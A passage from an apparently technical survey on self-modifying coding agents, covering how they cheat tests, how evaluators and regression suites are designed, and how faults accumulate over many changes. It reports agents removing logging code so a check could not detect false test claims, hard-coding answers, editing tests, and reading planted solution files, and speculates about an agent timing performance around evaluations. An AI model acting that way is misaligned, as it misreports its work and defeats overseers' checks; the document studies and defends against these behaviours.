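GenProg could change only the program under repair, but a self-modifying agent may also be able to change the code that produces the evidence about its own behaviour. An agent did this in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine that aimed to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. The check looked for markers that the harness wrote to a log whenever the agent really used a tool. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, so the check had nothing to detect.

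Zhang and colleagues kept the agents from changing the archive or the choice of parents, but the agents could edit the logging code, which was part of their harness. An agent can therefore defeat a check without editing the check.

Agents cheat much more often when an honest solution may not pass the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 contest problems, with the test cases and the test script in a folder the agents could edit. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, all with 2025 models, hard-coded answers or changed the tests in 0.7% to 2.1% of cases. The rates were 22% to 44% on the other nine problems, whose tests rejected some correct answers. Nine problems are a small sample, but an agent that writes its own tests will sometimes write wrong ones and have to choose between cheating and failing.

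Claude Code also submitted partial solutions on 20.7% of the problems with sound tests. A typical one solved small inputs by brute force and returned a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues don't count this as cheating, since it may be an honest best effort. This distinction doesn't matter for a gate, because code that works only on inputs like those in the tests is wrong.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for every task to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating them. GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks from real code repositories that had contradictory tests, although the prompt told it to stop and report a flawed test. Some agents edited the tests. Others returned an object that counts as equal to any value, or kept a count of calls so that the same input could give two different answers.

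*The Verification Horizon* (2026) documents similar behaviour in repository tasks and also reports cases where an agent reasons about the hidden tests and the grading process while deciding on its patch.

Newer models still take such opportunities. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder called "admin", containing the reference solution and the tests, to each of 89 command-line tasks. The table shows the share of runs in which a monitor recorded the agent opening these files.

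| Model | No instruction | Vague warning against exploiting flaws | Told to avoid solution and test files | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |

The first column probably overstates the problem. A note in the folder explained what the files were but didn't forbid reading them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read them and offered to start again without them. The vague warning is closer to what an agent's designers can manage, because they don't know in advance which loophole exists. A specific ban works much better but can still fail. In one task, GLM-5.2 had already run the solution and test scripts when it reasoned that the ban covered only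 reading them.

Roth and colleagues also ran four of these models, all except Gemini, on the two older benchmarks. The models cheated in at most 2% of runs on EvilGenie and in 78% to 100% on ImpossibleBench. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often with the planted folder and least often on ImpossibleBench. A low rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model won't cheat on a different check.

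### One model on both sides

Even without cheating, code can pass its tests because both contain the same error. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, call this a self-confirming loop. If the same model produces the work and evaluates it, it tends to make the same errors in both, and the loop reinforces the mistakes the model is most confident about. These errors are harder to find than cheating because the stored tests are intact, the code is a real attempt at the task, and every test passes.

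Chen and colleagues rank formal proofs as the strongest check, followed by executed tests, model judges and a model's confidence in its own answer. They report that systems with stronger checks showed stronger improvement in the 1,250 papers they collected, but they describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. A test written by the agent is hard to place in this ranking. Running it is a mechanical check, but if the model supplied the expected result, a pass shows only that the code's output matches the model's answer.

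They also cite an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. Without outside information, the amount of new content per round fell by 55%. It rose again after a single verification step in the third round. The decline could mean that the answers were finished, so the recovery after an outside check is better evidence that the models needed outside information.

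### What each defence stops and costs

Zhong and colleagues compared three kinds of access to the tests on their impossible repository tasks. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. With read-only tests, the agents again did well on ordinary tasks and could no longer pass by editing the tests, but they could still write code that treated the test inputs as special cases.

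A self-modifying agent must not be able to edit the test runner, its clock or the records the runner relies on. Otherwise an edit to the harness can remove the evidence, as happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A separate process should start the candidate and observe the results directly. Because the loop can't improve the protected code, a person has to maintain it.

Read-only tests also prevent the agent from correcting a wrong test, so it needs a way to object. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the option to stop and ask for a person. The cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. The option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Each request also takes someone's time, and if the loop runs without people, it can only set the candidate change aside.

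Hidden tests catch code written just to pass the visible ones, provided they test something different. Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten test cases per problem, but in three instances a shortcut by Claude Code passed those too, because the whole test set covered the problem poorly. Hidden tests are also less useful for repair, because once the gate returns a failing input to the agent, that input is no longer hidden and the loop has to write or obtain a replacement.

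A different author should write the tests, because the code's author can repeat the same mistakes in both. In SRT's trial, each agent's own model wrote the worst checks for it, and Konstantinou and colleagues found that even a fresh session of the same model, without the code, detected more faults. A fresh session only has to read the task description again. A second model adds fees and may still make some of the same errors, since models learn from much of the same text. The Kitchen Loop applies the same principle by using a deliberately weak model as a separate evaluator.

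Freezing the suite during a decision stops the tests from changing to fit the candidate. SRT found that accepted repairs did harm far more often when the gate redrew the tests with the candidate in view. Freezing takes no extra computation, but the loop may reject a good candidate because a wrong test can't be fixed until the decision is over.

Human review is the last safeguard against a weakened test. A program can find every changed test file by comparing the files with their stored copies, so people only have to judge whether each change was justified. Some changes will be harmless. Gemini CLI, for example, sometimes deleted the test script after its solution passed, apparently to tidy up, and its solutions were correct.

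Model judges can further reduce the amount of human review, but they do worse on large codebases. In *EvilGenie*, automatic checks left people only 27 cases to review, and GPT-5 as a judge missed no clear case of cheating that the researchers knew of. The judges that Zhong and colleagues tested detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on repository tasks, which are more like changes to a harness. Someone who reviewed only the changes that such a judge flagged would miss many of the bad ones.

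### Hillis's evolving test cases

All these defences protect a suite that stays the same while the code changes. An alternative is to let the tests improve too, as the computer scientist Danny Hillis did in 1990 with sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. The aim is to sort any input in as few steps as possible. The best network known at the time for 16 numbers had 60 steps.

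Hillis evolved a large population of sorting networks by selection and random change. At first, the best network had 65 comparisons. Most networks soon sorted most of the test inputs, so the tests hardly distinguished between them. He then added a second population of small sets of test inputs. A network scored well if it sorted the inputs it was given, and a set of inputs scored well if the network failed to sort them. The tests became concentrated on inputs that the current networks got wrong, and evolution produced a network with 61 comparisons.

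In this contest, the tests could differ only in their inputs. The correct output was always the input numbers in order, and a network could swap numbers but not drop them. Gabor and colleagues describe a case in which GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the only check was whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that passed by returning an empty list.

A contest between code and tests can also cycle through the same changes. If an agent keeps only the tests that its current version fails, it drops the waiting-command test once the shell tool has a time limit. Fifty rounds later, an edit could remove the limit without failing any test. The agent may then rediscover the test, restore the limit and drop the test again. A regression suite prevents this by keeping tests that the code already passes. Keeping old opponents serves the same purpose in other contests of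 this kind.

The contest also stalls if every version passes every test or every version fails every test, because the scores then can't be used to choose between versions. A test writer that also sets the expected results can make every version fail by requiring something impossible, such as a shell tool that returns the output of a three-minute build within a second. It should therefore earn credit only for tests that some correct version can pass, and deciding which versions are correct requires an oracle outside the contest.

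### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let evaluators evolve but choose among them using fixed data. The system builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine's archive and its way of choosing parents. For coding, each version in the archive contains a coder, a reviewer that accepts or rejects the coder's patches, and an agent that can edit both. The scoring code stays outside their reach. The search has four steps:

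1. One reviewer is in office. It stays frozen and judges the patches of every coder, alongside the benchmark's own tests.
2. Other versions' reviewers judge a fixed set of old patches that are already known to be right or wrong.
3. At set checkpoints, the reviewer with the best record on this fixed set takes office. The current one stays if there is a tie.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer and keeps the others.

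The comparison in step 3 allows for luck. If a reviewer has judged $S$ patches correctly and $F$ wrongly, its score is the value $b$ for which

$$\Pr(p<b)=0.05,\qquad p\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\,1+F).$$

Roughly, $b$ is a success rate that the reviewer very probably exceeds. A reviewer with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 has a $b$ of about 0.64, while one with 80 out of 100 has a $b$ of about 0.73. The second reviewer ranks higher despite its lower success rate because its record is longer.

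Step 4 keeps the search from mixing two standards, but rejudging old work takes time. The checkpoints therefore come after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations. If each checkpoint rejudges at most everything so far, the total for $B$ evaluations is at most

$$1+2+4+\dots+B<2B.$$

A checkpoint after every evaluation would require about $B^2/2$.

The evolved coder did slightly better than one from the same search with a fixed evaluator. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, it solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks with GPT-6 Astra at low effort, against 75.0% for the other coder, a gap of only two tasks out of 28. On Polyglot it solved 71.7% against 69.9%, a gap of three tasks out of 166.

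The reviewers' verdicts also seem unlikely to have caused the gain on DeepSWE. Every reviewer before the last one accepted at least 82% of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests, and the search had produced its best coder before the last reviewer came into use. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such lenient reviewers give the search almost no signal. Another possible explanation for the gain is shared code. Of the accepted code changes, 83% altered code that the coder and reviewer shared, so work on one could improve the other.

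The last reviewer did distinguish good patches from bad ones, accepting 35.0% of the passing patches and 20.8% of the failing ones. But as the only gate, it would have rejected about two-thirds of the good patches.

The winning coder has instructions to add new regression tests and leave existing ones unchanged. The search with the fixed evaluator produced almost the same rule. These tests check the product the coder is working on, not its own harness, but the rule would also suit tests of the harness.

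### When no benchmark can score the work

Evaluators that evolve matter more where no fixed tests exist. Iacob and colleagues also evolved agents that write scientific papers, with reviewers whose verdicts they compared with real acceptance decisions. To test the design, they kept one reviewer throughout a run. It matched the human decisions only about 78% of the time, and by the end it accepted all 75 of the writer's papers, so its verdicts could no longer guide the search. When they replaced reviewers during the run, agreement with the human decisions rose above 90%.

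Papers from the evolved writer had a 40.5% acceptance rate from a panel of four automated reviewers, compared with 21.8% for papers from the fixed-evaluator search. One of the four reviewers had evolved alongside the writer, but without it the evolved writer's rate was still higher, at 43.7% compared with 25.7%. No human expert judged the papers.

The result for mathematical proofs is less robust. The evolved prover scored 4.33 out of 7 on average, against 4.07 for a human-designed system. But one of the three graders had evolved in the same search as the prover. The other two gave the evolved prover and the human-designed system 4.03 and 4.08 respectively, so the evolved prover's apparent lead depended on that grader.

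Iacob and colleagues also found that a reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones, a bias that accuracy on human papers could not reveal. In their own system, they collected the AI-written papers that each outgoing reviewer had accepted and gave new reviewers credit for rejecting them. The chosen reviewer then accepted AI-written and human papers at similar rates, but its agreement with human decisions fell from 84% to 80%. This correction assumes that most of the collected papers were bad, but no person checked them.

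### Fixed tests or changing tests

Iacob and colleagues cite *The Verification Horizon* for the argument that no fixed check stays adequate as a loop continues. Evidence for this includes the reviewer that accepted all 75 papers and the inflated scores that Hu and Tang measured on reused tasks. But a loop that sets its own standard can raise its score by lowering the standard, or confirm an error that the code and the tests share. The first problem is a reason to replace tests that no longer distinguish good versions from bad ones, and the second is a reason to judge the replacements by something the agent can't change.

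The Red Queen Gödel Machine does both, but its fixed data can also support only a limited number of reviewer replacements. Suppose each reviewer judges all $N$ patches in the fixed set, and a new reviewer replaces the current one only if it judges at least one more patch correctly. There can then be at most $N$ replacements, and any further progress needs new patches with known verdicts. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the fixed data can mislead the reviewers, and that even good data limits them to the distinctions it contains.

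An agent could apply the same design to its regression suite by storing old versions of its code with known behaviour. For the shell tool, these would include the original that hangs, the version that kills a three-minute build, and a version known to handle both cases correctly. A proposed suite must fail the bad versions for the right reason and pass the good one before it replaces the old suite. The agent can add to this collection when a person or a measured result confirms a new fault, but it can't remove or relabel anything by itself.

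This would catch a suite that has lost an old test or lowered a standard, but not a fault that nobody has confirmed yet. The repaired shell tool kills long, silent calculations, but the collection might well include it as the good version. A new suite that correctly failed the tool would then look wrong. The collection therefore needs occasional correction from outside the loop, for example when a user reports a lost calculation.

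## How small errors accumulate over many accepted changes

Even a suite fully independent of the code will accept some harmful changes. Each accepted fault stays in the harness until something removes it, and until then it can affect every later task and self-edit. The agent can therefore become worse after a few hundred rounds even if nearly every decision to accept or reject a change was correct.

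### An illustration with 100 changes

Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes to its harness, and 10 of them are harmful. In the trial by Cheng and colleagues, their suite caught 59.9% of harmful changes, while the repository's own tests caught 25.3%. At those rates, their suite would let through about 4 of the 10 harmful changes, and the repository's tests would let through about 7.5.

The better suite looks good one decision at a time. If it also rejects 4% of the harmless changes, more than 95% of the changes it accepts are harmless. But if each proposal independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance that no harmful change gets through in 100 proposals is

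$$(1-0.1\times 0.401)^{100}\approx 0.017.$$

The suite would have to catch about 99.5% of harmful changes to give a 95% chance of a clean run. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that the gains guaranteed at each step add up over a run if the total error risk across all steps stays within a budget for the whole run, as SGM also requires.

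After 1,000 proposals, the better suite would have let through about 40 harmful changes. The next table shows the expected number of faults when we change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | After 100 proposals | After 1,000 | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.0 | 40 | Grows steadily |
| All harmful changes are in a module where the suite catches 42% | 5.8 | 58 | Grows steadily, but faster |
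| Each fault that gets through leads to a new test | 3.2 | 7.9 | Levels off at 8 |
| Each fault has a 1% chance of repair per round | 2.5 | 4.0 | Levels off at 4 |
| Each fault makes later proposals worse | 4.4 | 128 | Grows faster and faster |

The row on new tests assumes 20 equally common kinds of harmful change, 8 of which the suite misses. Each of the 8 gets through once, then the agent discovers it and adds a test that permanently blocks that kind. The total number of harmful changes accepted stops growing only if the list of kinds is finite. An agent that keeps adding features also adds new ways to break them. If every 100 changes bring two new kinds that the suite misses, the total keeps growing by up to two per 100 changes. Someone also has to discover each fault before the agent can add a test for it.

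Clustering is worst in untested behaviour, where all ten harmful changes pass whatever the suite's average catch rate. The gate makes this clustering more likely because it rejects harmful changes to well-tested code. Repairing a candidate until the suite passes has a similar effect, since the only faults left are in untested behaviour.

Harmful changes can also cluster in particular runs. If the ten in each run share one cause, and the suite catches either all of them or none, about six runs in ten keep none of them and the other four keep all ten. The average is still four faults per run. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that keep lasting notes and instructions. Severe losses were concentrated in a few runs, so average performance could improve while individual agents got much worse. The paper's safeguards cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but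 raised missed improvements from 0% to 16.5%. In the model, halving the rate of harmful changes makes faults accumulate half as fast, but they still don't level off.

The last row applies especially to self-modifying agents, because an agent with faults in its code writes its own next edits. Each remaining fault is assumed to add half a percentage point to the 10% chance that a proposed change is harmful. The true size of this effect is unknown, but even a small effect would make faults accumulate at an increasing rate instead of a steady one.

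### Whether repairs keep pace

In the repair row, each round adds about 0.04 faults on average. Each existing fault has a 1% chance of being repaired per round, so when there are four faults, repairs also remove about 0.04 per round and the number stays around four. Repairs make the loss level off only if they continue at that rate.

Later edits often undo earlier damage. Hamm and Zhang simulated loops of 300 decisions in which an edit that helps one category of task can hurt another. With moderate conflict between categories, a greedy gate let some category fall more than 20 points below its starting score in up to 67% of runs, but at most 5% of runs still had such a loss at the end. The same happened when a small language model edited its own prompt. Without a check on each category, 13 of 30 runs had a loss in some category at some stage, but none still had it at the end. In one run, the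 average rose from 39% to 61% while the score on simple geometry fell from 29% to 8%. Testing only the final prompts would have missed all of these losses, but users of the intermediate versions would have encountered them.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, found that repairs become rarer as a loop continues. They studied agents that revise the software for storing and retrieving information from past conversations, and counted the questions that each revision repaired and broke. Leaving out random variation, a simplified form of their equation for the change in accuracy is

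$$\Delta p\approx(1-p)\,\rho-p\,h,$$

where $p$ is the accuracy before the revision, $\rho$ the share of wrong answers it repairs and $h$ the share of right answers it breaks. With $\rho=10\%$ and $h=5\%$, an agent at 50% accuracy gains 2.5 points per revision. At 67% the two terms cancel and accuracy levels off, although every revision still breaks 5% of what worked. If the easy repairs then run out and $\rho$ falls to 5%, the next revision costs the agent 1.7 points.

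Measurements across six methods and three benchmarks fit this account. In all 18 settings, revisions repaired fewer questions each in the second half of a run than in the first. In 16 of them, late revisions broke at least as many questions as they repaired. In one loop, the share of all questions repaired per revision fell from 8.7% to 1.2%, while the share broken rose from 1.8% to 2.3%. These figures include rejected revisions, so they describe the proposals available to the gate late in a run and don't show that the agent's performance actually declined.

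Regressions persist mainly because each revision changes something all questions share, such as the answer prompt or the retrieval settings. Many recorded repairs were also due to chance. In one system, Fang and colleagues ran the versions before and after each late revision three times each. Only 4 of the 98 recorded repairs failed all three runs before the revision and passed all three after it.

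### A rising score and a worsening agent

In the model, all the damage comes from the gate's mistakes. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that an agent can get worse at every step even when the gate makes no mistakes by its own measure. Their gate gives each task a time limit and accepts a change exactly when the changed program solves more tasks within that limit. The true score counts every task the program eventually solves, however long it takes.

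The construction uses $2k$ tasks and $k$ updates:

1. The first version solves all $2k$ tasks, but each takes slightly longer than the limit. Its time-limited score is 0 and its true score is $2k$.
2. Each update makes the program solve one of the slow tasks at once.
3. The same update makes the program give a wrong answer on another slow task.
4. After $k$ updates no slow tasks are left. The program solves $k$ tasks quickly and fails the other $k$, so both scores are $k$.

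With six tasks, the versions look like this:

| Version | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update because each one raises the time-limited score by one. It cannot detect the loss because the broken task already counted as a failure. This can happen even if the agent isn't cheating and knows nothing about the gate.

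A regression suite has the same weakness if it stores only tests that the program passes within the time limit, because slow tasks never enter it. Suppose the shell tool's test runner stops each test after five minutes. A twenty-minute calculation fails on every version, so an edit that breaks long calculations and speeds up a short one looks like a pure improvement.

The proof shows that such a decline is possible, not that it is common. Real edits rarely pair exactly one gain with one loss. But time limits are standard in these loops (SICA stopped every run after 300 seconds), and pressure to be fast can lead an agent to give up early on slow tasks.

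As a remedy, Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short time limit for each round and periodically re-evaluating with a longer one. Once the limit is long enough for the slow tasks, the measured score equals the true score and shows the decline. Each update in the construction breaks one task, so re-evaluating every ten rounds would reveal the loss before it exceeded ten tasks. If the longer evaluation takes ten times as long as the usual one, this schedule doubles the total testing time. The same construction can still hide losses under the longer limit by using even slower tasks, so that limit should exceed the time of the longest task that users need.

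Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the decline can grow if the source of the proposed changes adapts to the evaluation schedule. An agent that knew the date of the next long evaluation could restore its performance on slow tasks just before it and let that performance fall again afterwards. Random dates would prevent this, but the agent could still get worse at tasks that take longer than even the larger time limit.

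### Changes that do harm only together

Some changes legitimately pass every test and do damage only in combination. *HarnessX* describes a case from a benchmark of customer-service conversations for a telecom company. The loop added one reminder to the agent's instructions in each of five rounds. Compliance with the rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as later reminders began to conflict with earlier ones. A sixth reminder reduced it to 80.7%. Two rounds later, the loop detected the pattern and replaced all the reminders.

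The loop's no-regression rule missed this because it gave the agent two attempts at each task. A task whose success rate drops from 95% to 80% still has a 96% chance of at least one success in two attempts. On GAIA, a single harness fell from 73.8% in round 4 to 49.5% in round 15 under the same rule. When the loop kept separate harnesses for different groups of tasks, it ended at 87.4%, its highest score of the run. Separate harnesses limit how many tasks one edit can affect, although edits within a group can still conflict.

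Conflicts between accepted changes could make the loss grow faster than faults in single changes do. If each pair of accepted changes has a 0.1% chance of a harmful conflict that the tests miss, 100 changes contain 4,950 pairs and about 5 such conflicts, while 200 changes contain about 20. Testing combinations helps, but Yi and colleagues found with SRT that these tests miss more as more skills are changed together.

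Accepted changes can also remove backup safeguards. Suppose the shell tool refuses to delete files outside the project, and the harness separately asks for confirmation before any such deletion. An edit that removes either safeguard changes no test result, because the other one still works. Hamm and Zhang note that no rule based on scores can reject such an edit. If a later edit removes the second safeguard, a test of the whole agent may fail and block that edit, but the first safeguard will still be missing. The suite can prevent this by testing each safeguard with the other switched off.

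### Comparing with the first version

Most regression checks compare a candidate with the incumbent and allow a small drop, since otherwise chance failures would block good changes. Each accepted candidate becomes the new incumbent, so these drops can add up. Suppose an agent solves 60% of geometry tasks and 30% of arithmetic tasks, and the check requires a higher average but allows each category to drop by up to 5 points. It would accept ten edits in a row that each lowered geometry by 5 points and raised arithmetic by 6. The average would rise from 45% to 50%, while geometry would fall from 60% to 10%.

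Hamm and Zhang prove that comparing each candidate with the first version prevents this. With exact scores, the gate would stop the series after the first edit. With estimated scores, no category can fall below its starting level by more than the tolerance plus twice the largest estimation error, however many changes the gate accepts. In their simulations with strong conflict, some category fell more than 20 points below its start in 20% to 58% of runs when the gate compared candidates with the incumbent, and in under 1% of runs when it compared them with the first version.

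Comparing each change with the first version protects only the abilities the agent started with. In the same simulations, some category still fell more than 20 points below its best score in up to 66% of runs. Comparing with the best score so far in each category reduced this to at most 2%. Both checks also block some useful changes. In the prompt-editing trial, the agent gained 44 points with a greedy gate, about 6 points less when changes were compared with the first version, and 10 points less when they were compared with the best scores.

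An agent can avoid most of these extra runs by comparing the current version with the first one periodically instead of at every decision. This also makes slow losses easier to measure, because they add up over many changes while the random error in a comparison stays about the same size. Suppose ten changes each lower the success rate by 2 points, taking it from 80% to 60%. On 100 tasks, a comparison of two neighbouring versions has a typical error of about 6 points, which is too large to reveal a 2-point loss. The total loss of 20 points is more than three times that error. The agent should rerun the first version each time with the same model and tools as the current one, or the effect of an outside change, such as a new model, will look like drift.

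### Keeping the evidence and a way back

To undo a decline, the agent needs to keep every accepted version, along with its parent, its stated purpose, the model and suite used, and the result of each test. A total score isn't enough, because it stays the same when a revision fixes five questions and breaks five others. If one change caused the decline, the agent can find it by testing versions halfway through the history, as with the Kitchen Loop's weekly check. If many small losses caused it, removing one change won't undo it, so the agent can return to the last version that compared well with the first and resubmit the later changes, one at a time, to a stronger suite.

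The agent also needs tests that never influence which changes it accepts. In one loop that Fang and colleagues studied, accuracy rose by 16.2 points on the questions used to accept revisions but by only 3.8 points on other questions. The reserved tests should include slow tasks and combinations of features, and samples of users' recent work would help cover behaviour the suite misses. The results should go to a person or a separate monitor, not to the part of the agent that writes edits. If a poor result leads to a rollback, the reserved tests have influenced which version survives, so the next comparison needs some new ones.

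## What long sequences of changes show about stability

Whether faults accumulate as an agent keeps changing code depends on rates that can be measured only over long runs. Most long records come from agents that maintain other people's software, because a project's history provides a series of tasks. These records apply to self-modification by analogy, since in both cases the agent starts each change from the code it left behind. However, an agent that maintains a web library doesn't get worse at programming when it breaks the library.

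### The same task from two starting points

If an agent does worse on its third task than on its first, the third task may be harder, or the agent's earlier edits may be getting in the way. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these explanations by running every later task twice. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. The agent starts one run from code containing the developers' earlier changes and the other from the code it produced itself in the earlier tasks. The instructions, model and hidden tests are the same, and every task begins in a fresh session, so only the starting code differs.

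Before the trial, the researchers replayed the developers' changes in order. They kept only sequences in which the tests of earlier tasks still passed after each change, except where a later change deliberately redefined the behaviour. So if an earlier test fails during an agent's run, the agent's code is at fault.

Five coding systems, including Claude Code and mini-swe-agent, each worked with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of runs on second and third tasks. In the two middle columns of the table, a task counts as solved only if all earlier tests also pass. The last column excludes the earlier tests.

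| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Solved from the developers' code | Solved from the agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| Passes them, and the new task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | −1.1 points |

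All ten combinations of system and model solved fewer new tasks when they built on their own code. The average loss was 5.6 points, and it grew to 14.0 points when the earlier tests also had to pass. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the run that went on to build on its own code scored 1.8 points higher, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the loss. The gap on new tasks widened from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. No combination kept more than 24% of its sequences correct through all three tasks.

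Two-thirds of the later tasks began from agent code that already failed earlier tests. The agents almost never repaired these failures, but they hadn't been asked to and couldn't see the tests. Some failures led to new ones in later tasks. In one project, an agent had to add a function that reads a set of changes from a string. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the string into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let a related part of the program accept strings. The agent copied the faulty approach from its earlier code and failed again. The same agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code.

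The disadvantage disappeared where the agent's code passed every earlier test. Removing the few tasks that earlier edits had solved by accident made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the last row runs from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better than the developers' code.

### Why this favours regression suites without proving that they work

The result favours regression suites because the damage was in behaviour that tests can detect. If agent-written code had been harder to build on even when every test passed, a suite would have helped little, and an agent would also have needed a measure of code quality. Pan and colleagues looked for such measures, but the size of the earlier change, its complexity and the number of other parts that depend on it all failed to predict when the change would hurt the next task. The analysis had only 36 cases of harm, so it could have missed a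 moderate effect.

But no agent in the trial had a regression suite, because the tests were hidden and no version of the trial let agents run the tests of earlier tasks. The agents had got the passing code right unaided, mostly on easier tasks. An agent that had to pass a suite before keeping a change would also produce code that it got wrong at first and then patched until the tests passed. Such code may be a worse basis for later changes. In SRT's trial, skills that needed three repairs passed fewer of the checks on new inputs than skills that needed none.

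Most of the failures at the start of the second task came from features that had never fully worked, rather than from regressions in the strict sense. The agents had failed the first task in about 57% of the sequences. A gate would have rejected the faulty attempt and kept the old code, but the feature would still have been missing when the next task needed it. In 28% of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change, which left the project in much the same state as a rejection would have.

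Passing every earlier test did not always protect the next task. In a project that schedules jobs, an agent had to make the program run on Python 3, which lacks a function that the program used. The developers defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests of the first and second tasks. Later code relied on the file-wide definition, so in the third task 8 of 10 tests failed for the agent that had built on its own version. No test of existing behaviour could have caught this, because the code that needed the definition did not exist yet.

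### Regressions over twenty rounds

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed agents for up to 20 rounds on each of 100 tasks. In each task, the agents start with an old version of a Python project and have to make it pass the tests of a later version. The two versions are on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes apart. In every round, an "architect" agent reads the tests that the current code fails and writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" agent then edits the code, and an outside system runs the tests. The agents may not run any tests themselves.

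This loop provides feedback but has no check that can reject a change. If a round breaks ten working tests, the next round still starts from that code, and the architect may or may not include the broken tests among its five requirements.

Most of the 20 models completed fewer than 25% of the tasks without a regression in any round. Only two, both Claude Opus models, exceeded 50%. These rates are compatible with a fairly low risk per round. A model with a 7% chance of breaking something in each round would get through 20 rounds without a regression about 23% of the time, and through 100 rounds less than 0.1% of the time.

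The evidence on how regressions change over the rounds is much weaker. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, but if each model's trend were as likely to go up as down, 12 or more would go up about a quarter of the time. The share of tests that each regression broke became smaller for 11 of the 20. Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that models finish the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones, making small edits that often break something small.

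Their main score rewards agents that hold up late in a run. After each round $i$, the code gets a value $a_i$, which is 0 if it passes as many tests as at the start, 1 if it passes as many as the later version, and −1 if it passes none. The score is

$$e=\frac{\sum_i \gamma^i a_i}{\sum_i \gamma^i},$$

where a $\gamma$ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent's values over three rounds are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another's are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Both average 0.5, but with $\gamma=2$ the first scores 0.46 and the second 0.54. When the researchers raised $\gamma$, the GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models fell in the ranking, while the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. A single average can therefore hide which agents are declining. A self-modifying agent should care most about the late rounds, because the latest version is usually the one in use.

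The trial dates from March 2026, and each provider's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, so current models would probably break less. But SWE-Maintain, which used newer models, still found failing tests in most of the inherited code.

The two benchmarks suggest different conclusions about code quality. In SWE-CI, successful code from all 20 models scored worse than the developers' code on an index that penalises complicated logic. In SWE-Maintain, agent-written code that passed its tests did not hinder later changes. The index may measure something that hinders agents less than people, or three tasks may be too few for complexity to matter.

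### A harness that grew without solving more bugs

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, studied changes to a harness, Alibaba's open-source coding agent Qwen Code. The project's contributors made the changes, so this was not self-modification, but a self-modifying agent rewrites the same kind of code. The researchers ran each of 35 successive releases twice on the same 50 bug repairs from SWE-bench Verified, always with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B.

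The releases solved 30.5% of tasks on average, with no significant trend. The share ranged from 23% to 39%, and one of the earliest releases reached 39%. Meanwhile, the agent became much more expensive to run. The number of tokens (word fragments) processed per task rose 71%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. The instructions and tool descriptions at the start of a run had grown by about 8%, and runs took 18% more turns. Because the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn, these two increases multiplied.

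Some of the variation in solved tasks between releases is due to chance. The two runs of a task disagreed 12.3% of the time, which implies a typical random error of about 2.5 points in a release's score. If all 35 releases had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a gap of about 10 points between the best and worst scores, compared with the 16 points the researchers measured.

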